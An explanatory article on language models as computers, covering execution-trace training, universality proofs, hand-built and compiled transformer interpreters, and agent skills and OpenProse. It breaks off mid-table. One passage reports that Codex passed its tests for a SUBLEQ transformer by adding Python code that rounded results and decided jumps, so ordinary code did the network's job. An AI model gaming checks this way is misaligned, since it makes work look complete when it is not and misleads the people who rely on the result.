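Most of the code in a model's training data comes with no record of what happens when it runs. Training on execution traces supplies that record. This training can make errors rarer, but it cannot rule them out the way an interpreter built directly into a network's weights could.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs for them and recorded traces of more than 1.5 million runs. Training on these traces raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at predicting the complete program state after the next line from 10.6% to 96.3%. But adding traces to the training mix gave little or no improvement when the model wrote new code.

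Meta's Code World Model (2025) trained on Python traces and on recordings of agents working in software environments. Chen and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter version on traces raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Learning to trace code evidently does not automatically make a model better at writing it.

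The benefit may come when a model uses its traces to check its own work. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) first turned recorded traces into plain English explanations. They discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output and trained models on about 80 million of the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CRUXEval rose from 48.5% to 75.5%. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for correctly predicting a program's output and −1 for a wrong prediction. After both kinds of training, Code World Model correctly predicted 85.0% of outputs on one set of contest programs, compared with 57.7% for the version Meta released.

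They trained another version to both write and trace programs. It writes a solution to a contest problem, predicts what the solution will print for the sample inputs, and revises the solution if the prediction differs from the expected output. Its first attempts were right 57.8% of the time and its final ones 63.2%. Using real execution instead of predictions raised the final figure to 65.3%, so the predictions gave most of the benefit of running the code.

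The same procedure lowered the released Code World Model's score by 4.8 points, because the model predicted outputs badly and tended not to use the results. Even the specially trained models have trouble with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms. Maimon and colleagues think simulation is most useful where running the code is expensive or impossible.

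## Proofs that a prompted language model is a universal computer

Several papers prove that a prompted language model can carry out any algorithm, even though a model that traces code makes occasional mistakes, which ruin the result over a long run. The proofs are sound, but they use the model as one part of a larger machine and depend heavily on the other parts.

### Turing machines

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to define what it means to calculate by following rules. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules. The matching rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. The tape can be as long as the calculation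 requires.

Several of these proofs use a machine that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, labelled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, staying in A after a 1 and changing to B after a 0. In state B, it turns a 0 into a 1, moves right and changes to C. If it starts in state A at the left end of a tape containing 1100, it passes both 1s and the first 0, then turns the last 0 into a 1.

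A Turing machine built for addition can only add. But Turing showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine, along with the input. Ordinary computers use the same principle to run new programs without new hardware. The 15-state machine is universal, although its table covers only 30 combinations of state and symbol.

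According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove this, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every known model of computation is consistent with the thesis. So showing that a system can imitate one universal machine is enough to show that it can run any algorithm.

### Lag systems

A language model reads text and adds more to the end, but it cannot move back and forth along a tape and change what is there. In 1963, the logician Hao Wang described a kind of machine that works similarly, called a Lag system. At each step, it reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the rule that matches them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

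A toy version, based on a construction by Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, reads two letters at a time. A capital letter marks the position of the head. The toy has three rules:

- If both letters are small, add the first letter to the end.
- If only the second letter is a capital, add the first letter as a capital.
- If only the first letter is a capital, add it as a small letter.

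| Step | String | Letters read | Letter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 2 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 3 | C d a B | C d | c |
| 4 | d a B c | d a | d |

After step 4, the string is `a B c d`, so the head has moved left from c to b. The system can do this while only reading from the front and writing at the end because the string works like a loop.

Moving the head right is harder. If the toy keeps running, the capital travels around the loop and reaches d after nine steps, but by then nothing in the string records where it started, so the system has no way to stop at the right cell. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by adding more kinds of mark. One stays at the starting point while two others go around at different speeds, until the slower one reaches the cell to the right.

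A Lag system resembles autoregressive decoding in that both add each output to the end of a text. But a chatbot's next token directly follows the text it has just read, while in the Lag version, software shows the model the oldest symbols and puts its reply at the far end of the string. If a model gave the right output for every pair of symbols, it could replace the Lag system's table of rules. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that this method might seem peculiar, since the model wasn't trained to work this way. They regard it as a natural extension of ordinary decoding because the two methods are identical when the whole text fits in the context window.

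### From 15 states to 1,857 rules

The most recent version of the proof, in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), first translates the 15-state machine into a Lag system. Each symbol of the Lag system combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is on that cell, and a mark used for moving the head. The translation takes 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. There are so many rules because each pattern needs a separate rule for every combination of symbols. Even the toy's three rules become 48 when written out for four letters.

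All but 14 of the rules read two symbols and add one. The other 14 add two symbols, which makes the string longer when the head reaches the end of the tape. Without these 14 rules, the string could never grow, and the system would not be universal.

The team gave each symbol its own pair of tokens and added an extra pair that means "stop". They then wrote the whole rule set into a system prompt for Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a language model that anyone can download. An automated search found wording that made the model follow the rules, working by trial and error and using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback.

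For the test, the team set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token, and fixed every other source of randomness. They gave the model each of the 1,857 pairs of symbols, and it produced the right output every time.

An outer loop turns these single answers into a computation. Ordinary software puts the system prompt in front of the first two symbols of the string and sends both to the model. It adds the reply, without the stop symbol, to the end of the string, then moves along by one symbol and repeats. Because the model gets every rule right, a string that matches the Lag system's string at one step also matches it at the next, so the two strings match for as long as the computation runs.

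The system prompt is the same whatever the user wants to compute. It makes the model behave like a processor, and the starting string contains the user's program, encoded as the contents of the tape. On each turn, the model only has to find the right line in a table already in its prompt. This is much easier than tracing a Python program, but the proof requires the model to do it without a single mistake.

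### Earlier versions of the proof

The 2024 paper used the same method with a less compact translation and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team later repeated the proof on a newer version of Gemini. Nobody could check that result after Google withdrew the model, so the team switched to Llama.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gave the first proof in the series, which used a Turing machine instead of a Lag system. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that held the tape, the position of the head and a prompt for each of the machine's 15 states. The prompt for state A, for example, contained an instruction to write 0, move right and go to state B, and a different instruction for when the current symbol was 1. The model had to output the instruction that applied, and simple software then changed the tape and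 fetched the next prompt. One state does the same thing for both symbols, so there were 29 cases to check instead of 30.

| Paper | Model | Where the rules are | Cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans, 2023 | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | A prompt for each state, in external memory | 29 |
| Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | System prompt | 2,027 |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 4 | System prompt | 1,857 |
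| Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026 | Untrained networks | Learned codebook | 1,857 |

In the 2023 version, external software stored the tape, tracked the head's position and wrote to the tape. The 2024 paper describes this reliance on external software as a weakness and presents the Lag system as a way to avoid it. The software in the later proofs does less, but it still stores the string and selects which part the model receives.

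### Untrained networks

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table. Lewandowski and colleagues showed that networks with random weights, which had never been trained on any text, could follow the same 1,857 rules.

A random network cannot read a system prompt, so the team trained a codebook made of two small networks instead. The encoder turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns lists of numbers back into symbols. The random network sits between them, taking in the codes for two symbols and outputting a code for the result. Training adjusted only the encoder and decoder, until the system reproduced all 1,857 rules correctly.

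The team tried three designs, including one based on the attention mechanism in transformers, with 30 random starting points for each. Some small networks failed, but every run succeeded once the lists were 64 numbers long.

They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but does not give it its computing power. They use "programmability" to mean how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. Training lets a model accept instructions in English instead of requiring a specially built code.

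### How much work do the codebook and the loop do?

The rules came from training the codebook on the complete rule set, not from training the random network. The codebook has 64 numbers for each of 250 symbols, or 16,000 in total, which is more than enough to store 1,857 rules.

The random network combines two symbols into a result, which the encoder can't do because it handles one symbol at a time. But many other fixed ways of mixing two lists of numbers might work just as well. One could test this by replacing the network with something very simple, such as multiplying the two lists number by number, and seeing whether training still finds a working codebook.

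In the proof's favour, the codebook only has to be learned once, and anyone can then run a new program by changing the starting string. The codebook therefore describes how one small machine works and does not store the answers to every problem the machine can solve.

The loop matters even more than the codebook. The 2024 paper proves that a 4-gram model, which is just a table of which symbols follow which, is universal when the same kind of loop stores the string for it. A neural network therefore doesn't need much ability to be universal in this setup.

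Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, make this argument in general form. They consider a fixed transformer with a fixed context window and ask what it can compute when different software decides what goes into the window:

| What the software does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Reads from the front and adds one token per step | What a Turing machine can with memory in proportion to the input |
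| Reads from the front and adds one or two tokens per step | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

A system that only summarizes cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because the summary must eventually leave something out. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have commands that summarize older text, but they can also save files and run programs, so this limit does not apply to the complete products. Cui and colleagues point out that if the software can run Python, the system is universal whatever the model does.

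Lewandowski and colleagues are therefore right that a language model needs no training to be part of a universal computer. But they go too far in inferring that an inherent computational limit cannot be the reason models fail tests of planning or logic. Those tests generally do not give the model a loop with unlimited memory, and a transformer that must answer immediately has provable limits.

### One transformer for every program

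A different kind of proof puts the user's program in the prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, prove that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They designed its weights by hand rather than training it.

The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B. The instructions move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. The whole language has 23 tokens. For example, this program changes the current cell of tape A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0:

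`A? +++@ A1 # A0 #`

`A?` followed by three plus signs means "if the cell contains 1, jump ahead three instructions", and `@` marks the end of the jump. If the cell contains 0, the transformer continues to `A1`, writes a 1, and halts at `#`. If the cell contains 1, it jumps to `A0`, writes a 0, and halts at the second `#`. The plus signs are needed because a program can be any length, and a finite set of tokens cannot include a separate token for every possible jump.

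As the transformer runs the program, it outputs a very compact execution trace that records each step. It has no other record of the tapes, so it computes the head positions and cell contents from the moves and writes so far.

Qiu and colleagues also rule out some ways the result could be trivial. The transformer cannot have memorized every computable function, because there are infinitely many and it is finite. The prompt cannot contain all the answers, because a finite prompt has to work for infinitely many inputs. The code that prepares the input and extracts the output runs too quickly to do the computation itself.

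Of these proofs, this proof comes closest to showing that a prompt is a program. But the prompt is in a formal language, and the transformer was designed to execute it. The proof does not show that a model trained on ordinary text executes an English prompt the same way.

### With and without written steps

The transformer in this proof has to write out its steps. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Michael Hahn that a transformer without written steps cannot even compute parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With written steps, the model can go through the string and write after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

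A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve much harder problems than parity. If the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to earlier work cited in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

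Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed precision is not universal, even when it writes out its steps. This is compatible with the result of Qiu and colleagues, who assume exact arithmetic and a context window that always holds the whole history. They calculate that the required precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Still, based on their estimate of how close two attention scores can be, a history of a million tokens might need about 100 bits per number, while language models usually use 16 or fewer.

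With fixed precision, the numbers that encode each token's position eventually begin to repeat because of rounding, and very small attention weights become zero. For example, no fixed-precision transformer can correctly answer every sum in the series 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, each of which has a different answer.

Perfect precision does not entirely solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues prove that if someone changes one token in an input of length n, before the last token, the scores for the next token change by at most:

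C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

Here L is the number of layers and C depends on the transformer. The effect of any one token shrinks towards zero as the input grows. But changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer, so the difference in probability between the right answer and a wrong one must become very small. A product that samples tokens would then often choose the wrong one. Without further assumptions about its training, it is still an open question whether a transformer with perfect precision can be universal when it always picks the most probable token.

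Running the model in a loop avoids these limits because the model never has to read a long input all at once. Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed-precision transformer becomes universal when simple software stores the data and passes the transformer a small part at a time.

They also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. One version of each model answered in a single reply and could write out its reasoning. The other version worked in a loop. The model chose one operation and worked it out in a separate request, then software that did no arithmetic put the result back into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy over the single reply by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air.

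On short expressions, the loop sometimes only matched a single reply or did worse, because every extra request is another chance to make a mistake. Over the whole test, GLM-4.5-Air got 83% of the expressions right with the loop and 73% without it. Its errors with the loop included 66 wrong calculations and 60 operations done in the wrong order.

### Is a universal computer possible with finite memory?

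One objection is that no real system has an endless tape. Schuurmans notes in the 2023 paper that a deterministic language model with a limited context window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Strictly speaking, a laptop is also a finite automaton, but people call it universal because it could run any program if they kept adding storage, without changing the processor.

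The Llama proof meets the same standard because the weights, the system prompt and the two-symbol window stay the same however long the string gets, and only the storage outside the model has to grow. Qiu and colleagues' transformer does not meet it, since a longer computation requires a larger window and more precise numbers. Cui and colleagues argue that results of this kind describe a family of larger and larger transformers, and that many papers have wrongly presented them as proofs about a single model.

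### The cost of the simulation

The Llama system would be absurdly slow. In the 2024 construction, when the string has n symbols, one step of the 15-state machine takes 2n requests to the model if the head moves left. If the head moves right within the tape, it takes:

n(n − 1)² + 3n

For a string of 100 symbols, one move left takes 200 requests and one move right takes 980,400. At ten requests per second, a single move right would take more than 27 hours, and even a simple program needs many moves.

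Universality is only about what a machine can eventually compute, so this does not affect the proof. Some other constructions also need less computation. In Qiu and colleagues' design, a computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t tokens. Qiao and colleagues' loop runs about once for each step of the Turing machine it imitates. But the Llama proof is the one about a trained model that people use, and it gives no reason to expect such a model to run long programs efficiently.

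### Is it enough to check each rule once?

The team checked the 1,857 rules one at a time, whereas a real computation would apply them millions of times. These checks are sufficient if the model is fully deterministic, because every request consists of the same system prompt and two symbols, and the team tested every request that can occur. In most tasks, checking steps separately would leave a serious gap because models often get less accurate as a run goes on, but here the model never sees the earlier steps.

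The argument depends entirely on that condition. Even at zero temperature, a server that processes several requests together can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes which token is most probable. If the model gave a wrong answer once in a million requests, it would complete a single move to the right on a 100-symbol string only about 38% of the time. Anyone using the system would need to run it on carefully controlled hardware or check its answers.

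### A prompt may exist without anyone finding it

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that because a suitable prompt exists for every computable behaviour, any failure to get that behaviour is, in principle, a failure to find the prompt. This is true, but the prompt the proof guarantees is not the kind people usually write. To sort a list of names this way, someone would have to write a sorting program, which an ordinary computer could already run in an instant, then translate it into a tape for the 15-state machine and encode the tape as pairs of tokens.

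The proof does not guarantee that a model will sort the names correctly when someone asks in English. Cui and colleagues point out that universality does not establish whether a model can learn a method, apply it to new cases or use it reliably. A universal model also has the same limits as every other computer. For example, no program can determine in every case whether another program will stop, so no prompt can make a model do it either.

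Lewandowski and colleagues accept that a good prompt can be hard to find, so they think researchers should judge models by their programmability. Their own series of papers gives some idea of how programmability varies. In 2023, Schuurmans could not get some models to work at all, although they could have been universal in principle. Even with Flan-U-PaLM, he had to keep the prompts very terse and rewrite every rule using only "if, then", because he could not get the model to handle "if, then, else" reliably.

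## A program interpreter built into a transformer's weights

Some researchers have built transformers that run programs, whereas a universality proof only has to show that a transformer could run any program. The researchers set the weights by hand, or write software that sets them, so that the network follows a program's instructions exactly.

### A punch card and a loop

Angeliki Giannou and colleagues described one such design in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023). The input holds a program, the memory the program uses, and a counter that marks the current instruction. Each pass through the transformer carries out one instruction and outputs an updated copy of the input, which is then used for the next pass.

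Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the paper, explains the design in *Can You Train a Computer?* The basic version has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three numbers, a, b and c. It subtracts the contents of memory cell a from cell b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues to the next instruction. The transformer has nine layers. The first fetches the instruction, the second fetches the two values, the middle ones subtract and store the result, and the last ones handle the jump.

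SUBLEQ is enough to write any program, although the programs are awkward. To add 3 and 5, for example, a program needs a spare cell containing 0. It subtracts 3 from the spare cell, leaving −3, then subtracts −3 from 5, leaving 8.

A looped transformer can overwrite its memory because each pass replaces the whole input. A chatbot cannot overwrite earlier text because it only adds tokens to the end. *Loom* (2026), a later looped design, also keeps the program and its memory in a block of fixed size.

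### Compilers that write weights

Giannou's team spent weeks setting weights by hand, but a compiler can do this automatically. RASP, a programming language from 2021, describes computations using operations that a transformer's layers can perform, and Tracr, from 2023, turns RASP programs into weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) added a language that can express loops and a compiler that can produce weights for Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly.

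These compilers usually produce a network for one task, such as sorting. The looped transformer is an interpreter, so the same weights can run any program that fits in the input.

Willison (2026) describes a paper which found that frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and modify another model's raw weights when given them as text.

### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta published a transformer that runs programs while writing one token at a time, as a chatbot does. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that compilers can translate C and other languages into. The user's C program becomes a list of WebAssembly instructions, which form the tokens of the prompt. The transformer then writes an execution trace, and its weights determine every token.

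The network is tiny compared with language models, which have billions of weights. It has 7 layers and represents each token with 36 numbers. The code in the post implies about 64,000 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

WebAssembly keeps its working values on a stack, where each new value goes on top. This is how the transformer adds 3 and 5, leaving out two fields at the end of each line of the trace:

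| Instruction in the prompt | Line of the trace | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 03 00 00 00` | `03 00 00 00 commit(+1)` | 3 |
| `i32.const 05 00 00 00` | `05 00 00 00 commit(+1)` | 3, 5 |
| `i32.add 00 00 00 00` | `08 00 00 00 commit(-1)` | 8 |
| `output 00 00 00 00` | `out(08)` | 8 |

The transformer then writes `halt`. Each number takes four bytes, with the least significant byte first, so 3 is `03 00 00 00`. The number after `commit` is the change in stack height. Addition removes two values and puts back one, so the change is −1. Each of the first three instructions produces five tokens (four bytes and a `commit`), which Tzamos gives as the maximum for any instruction.

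### Finding a value in the trace

The transformer has to find the top two values on the stack before it can add them. The trace contains these values but not an up-to-date copy of the stack, so the transformer must work out the stack's height and then look up the right entries.

It does both with attention, the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. In each attention head, the current token supplies a query and every earlier token supplies a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. The head scores each key by multiplying it with the query, number by number, and adding up the products. It then returns a blend of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys scored higher.

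If all the keys are the same, the head returns a plain average, which is enough to find the height of the stack. After the addition, the recorded changes are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, and multiplying that by the number of changes, 3, gives a height of 1.

Looking up an entry takes keys of two numbers. Something stored at index j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a search for index i uses the query (i, 1). The score is:

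2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is greatest when j = i. For example, in a search for index 3, the entries at indices 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8.

The correct entry always scores exactly 1 higher than its neighbours. Ordinary attention would give it only about half of the weight and mix in the neighbouring values, so Percepta's version takes only the value with the highest score. The margin also gets harder to detect as the index i grows, because the scores grow with i². The usual 32-bit format represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, so rounding could erase the margin beyond an index of about 4,096. The limit is about 95 million with 64-bit numbers and 16 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

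Overwriting a value creates another difficulty, even in 3 + 5. The transformer stores 3 at the first position on the stack and later stores 8 there. Both entries have the same key, so they get the same score. Tzamos's general rule is to average ties, which would give 5.5, but the program needs the latest value, 8. One fix is to add a small bonus to the key for newer entries, always less than 1 so that it never outweighs the difference between neighbouring indexes. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) analyses transformers in which each head returns the latest value stored under an exact key.

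### Why two numbers make the search fast

In ordinary decoding, an attention head compares its query with every earlier key. After a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons per head, so a long program slows down as it runs.

A key of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a query is a direction. The point furthest in that direction has the highest score. It is always on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band stretched around all the points would make. Software can store the hull's points in order. Along the relevant side of the hull, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so comparing two neighbouring points shows which way the peak lies. Each comparison can halve the number of points left to search, so the software can search a million points in about 20 comparisons.

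Keys with more numbers have no such simple order. Tzamos thinks the method extends to three numbers but quickly becomes less efficient after that. The network can still be large, because it can have any number of these small heads.

The claim of "exponentially faster inference" in the post's subtitle is true compared with ordinary attention. But an ordinary computer does not search its memory at all, because it uses the address in an instruction to go directly to the right location.

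### Speed, Sudoku and a rebuild

Tzamos reports that the transformer generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and can run for millions of steps without an error. In one demonstration, it ran a Sudoku solver that solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, three minutes is about 5.4 million tokens, or at least a million instructions.

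The solver was an ordinary program, so the result is evidence of accurate execution, not skill at Sudoku. Tzamos argues that if the solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it must be correct too. That holds only if the interpreter has no bugs and its numbers never round the wrong way. *Can LLMs be PROVABLE computers?* proposes cryptographic proofs that would let a user check that the network computed what it should.

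The post did not include the weights or the compiler, but a software architect with no background in machine learning had an AI system rebuild the design from the description in a day and a half. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reports a working interpreter with 12 kinds of instruction and only 964 parameters. On every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, its trace was identical to an ordinary interpreter's. This confirms that the lookup works and that the parts work together, although WebAssembly has far more instructions, roughly 200.

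The rebuild's search was 35 times as fast as a full scan of 50,000 entries because the scores have a single peak. The write-up calls the emphasis on convex hulls slightly misleading, and this is fair. Points of the form (2j, −j²) all lie on one curve and are all on the hull, so restricting the search to the hull excludes none of them.

Later in March, Percepta released transformer-vm, code that compiles programs into weights and includes the fast search. The rebuild has also grown, and its code page, *llm as computer*, lists 55 instructions and a fast version that runs at least 67 million steps per second. The more of the network's arithmetic this version skips to reach that speed, the more it resembles an ordinary interpreter.

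### Can training find such a computer?

People wrote the rules for these interpreters, so the networks aren't evidence that training on text produces anything similar. The rebuild included an attempt to train an interpreter instead. The best result was 39 perfect traces out of 50. The trained network could fetch both numbers from the stack but often failed to add them.

Papailiopoulos had more success with SUBLEQ. He asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to build a transformer that runs it. Ordinary training failed for both at first. Codex then passed the tests by adding Python code to the network to round results and determine when to jump, so ordinary code did much of the simulated computer's work. Claude Code set the weights by hand, which the instructions allowed.

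With several suggestions from Papailiopoulos, Claude Code then trained a standard transformer with 4.9 million parameters. The computer it learned has 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. Training used only single steps, mostly from random programs. An instruction changes only two of the 33 positions, so a network that copied its input would score about 94% without learning to execute instructions. Weighting errors at the changed positions 100 times as heavily solved this problem.

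The network correctly executed all of about 3,700 new single steps. It also ran multiplication, division, Fibonacci and square-root programs that it had never seen in full, and more than 99.5% of about 800 runs were correct. The longest correct run took 61 steps. Nearly all the mistakes were in copying cells that should have stayed the same.

Training can therefore produce a small general-purpose computer, at least when the data contains only correct steps. Ordinary training text rarely includes such steps. Even a model trained on them makes occasional errors, which would spoil a run of a million steps.

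### Is it a language model, and is it useful?

Percepta's interpreter has never learned from text and cannot read English, even though Percepta's title refers to LLMs. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, accurately classifies it as a dedicated machine for running traces. A prompt controls it the way code controls a processor, as with Qiu and colleagues' hand-designed transformer, but its reliability does not extend to models that take requests in English.

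The interpreter is also slow. It generates 30,000 tokens per second and needs up to five per instruction, so in the worst case it runs only 6,000 instructions per second. The processor it runs on can execute billions per second, and could run the same WebAssembly program directly.

Tzamos replies that a tool call returns only an answer, whereas the transformer's trace shows every step. But an ordinary interpreter can also print a log of its steps, and software can put that log in a model's context window. A trace of 5.4 million tokens would not fit in a million-token window, whichever system wrote it.

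The write-up of the rebuild makes a better argument, which is that a larger model might learn to use the interpreter through training if the interpreter is part of the network. Training traces an error back through a network's calculations, and it cannot do so through an outside tool. However, the interpreter picks a single highest score at each lookup and a single token at each step, and error signals do not pass through such choices without some approximation. Tzamos suggests blending the few best-scoring entries, which would help with the lookups.

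The case for building in a computer also depends on how badly models calculate without one. Tzamos overstated the problem in writing that the best models make mistakes even in basic addition and that multiplying two numbers is nearly impossible for them without tools. Willison tested Qwen3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, on sums of numbers with up to 13 digits, with the answers written in words. It got 1,195 of 5,070 right (24%) with reasoning turned off, and 167 of 169 (99%) with reasoning on and no calculator.

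The larger test used 30 sums for each combination of lengths and the reasoning test used only one, but the difference is far too big to be chance. Tzamos's remark fairly describes models that must answer at once. The length of an interpreter's runs is the stronger argument for it, because models that write out their steps still make mistakes in long programs.

### Putting a processor inside a general model

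Tzamos suggests pairing the interpreter with a general model, which would do the planning while the fast interpreter does the calculation. Others have since added their own processors to language models. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer adds layers to Qwen3.5-4B that act as a RISC-V processor. Drew Breunig followed in October 2026 with nesformer, which puts a Nintendo game console's processor into the same model. It can play Super Mario Bros, though Willison notes that it is very slow.

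*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes QwenPU, an extension of Qwenputer that can run a C program that is itself a very small language model, trained to write children's stories. The large model has to process about 25,000 tokens to produce each character of the story.

Chawla and Dhiman avoided most of this by compiling a story model directly into the added layers, with no processor in between. They trained the story model to use only small whole numbers, which bfloat16 can represent exactly. The large model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, now produces one character per token, and in tests of 300 characters its output was identical to that of the story model running separately. But this story model predicts text less well than the one QwenPU runs. The combined file is also 18.1 GB, while a model with 0.8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 GB in the same format.

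The two parts also barely interact. The large model's original layers contribute nothing while the story model writes. A separate program prompts the large model to answer whether a message requests a story, and starts the story model if "yes" scores higher than "no". The choice was right for 56 of 60 messages. The mistakes included a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

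Sah came closer to combining a language model with a built-in computer, though the built-in part is a calculator. A compiler adds circuits for whole-number arithmetic to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and to Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuits add and subtract numbers of up to six digits and multiply smaller ones. When an arithmetic problem comes up mid-sentence, the circuit writes the answer and the model continues the sentence. On 1,200 problems, Granite got 99.17% right and Qwen 100%, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% for versions of the same models trained on 12,800 examples.

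The added circuits barely affected the models' scores on language tests, and they never switched on in 11,134 checks with unrelated text. But they must compute each answer in a fixed number of layers, so they cannot run a loop that continues until some condition is met. Sah notes that a transformer has to run repeatedly and keep a trace to execute such a loop.

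## OpenProse and agent skills: written procedures that a model carries out

The processors built into transformers run programs in formal languages such as WebAssembly. People who call a prompt a program usually mean a less exact procedure, written in English, that a general-purpose model reads and follows. Developers now write many thousands of these and store them alongside their code.

### From prompt programming to agent skills

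In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell called their work with GPT-3 "prompt programming". At the time, people usually put a few solved examples in a prompt. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples often helped the model identify a task it had already learned rather than teaching it a new one, so a good description of the task could work as well or better.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized a broader version of the idea in a June 2025 talk. He called hand-written code Software 1.0, trained weights Software 2.0, and prompts Software 3.0, whose programming language is English.

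In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give a more careful definition. They count a prompt as a program if it accepts varying inputs and a model inside a piece of software interprets it to take actions or produce output. A prompt that turns any meeting transcript and an attendee's name into a to-do list qualifies, but a one-off request to fix a particular bug does not. The definition concerns how people use a prompt, so a prompt can meet it even if the model often gets the task wrong.

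Many of these prompts are templates inside ordinary code. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) gives the example of a prompt for picking a reputable link from a list of search results. The software fills in the user's query and the results each time.

Anthropic introduced the agent skills format in October 2025. A skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, that contains a name, a description and written instructions. Some folders also include scripts and reference documents. An agent reads the name and description of every available skill to decide whether one fits the request, and opens the rest of a skill only if needed.

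In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub that developers had revised several times. Nearly all contain step-by-step instructions, but only 14.6% include scripts. Only 35.2% include steps for checking the result, and about half cover what to do when something fails. A description of when to use the skill, which the agent needs to choose it, is missing from 28.9%. These figures are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and its labels matched people's on 88% of passages in a sample.

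Developers mostly revise skills by adding and refining detail. About 13% of changes simplify a skill or remove something from it, to save space in the context window. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that developers often rework procedures and background knowledge but rarely change the rules for how an agent should behave. According to *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), signs of poor design are common in skills and become more common as developers revise them.

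### A short OpenProse program

OpenProse, a language from 2026, gives written procedures some of the structure of code. It is itself a skill that users install in an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. In place of a conventional interpreter, it has a specification of about 1,200 lines, much of it in plain English, that describes a virtual machine and tells the model that it is that machine.

This program follows the example in the OpenProse README, with a different subject:

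```
agent researcher:
  model: sonnet

agent writer:
  model: opus

parallel:
  science = session: researcher
    prompt: "Find recent results on tidal power"
  market = session: researcher
    prompt: "List companies that build tidal turbines"

loop until **the draft meets publication standards** (max: 3):
  session: writer
    prompt: "Draft the article, or improve it"
    context: { science, market }
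```

The model first notes the two kinds of agent and the Claude model that each one uses. When it reaches `parallel`, it writes two tool calls in one reply. The surrounding software then starts two sessions that run at the same time, each with its own context window. Each researcher saves its findings in a file and returns only the file's location and a short summary. By default, the main session waits for both researchers, and the step fails if either one fails.

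When the model reaches `loop`, it checks the condition between the asterisks. There is no draft yet, so the model starts a writer session and gives it the locations of the two files. When the writer finishes, the model checks the condition again. The loop ends when the model judges that the draft is good enough, or after three passes.

| Part of the program | What carries it out | How exact it is |
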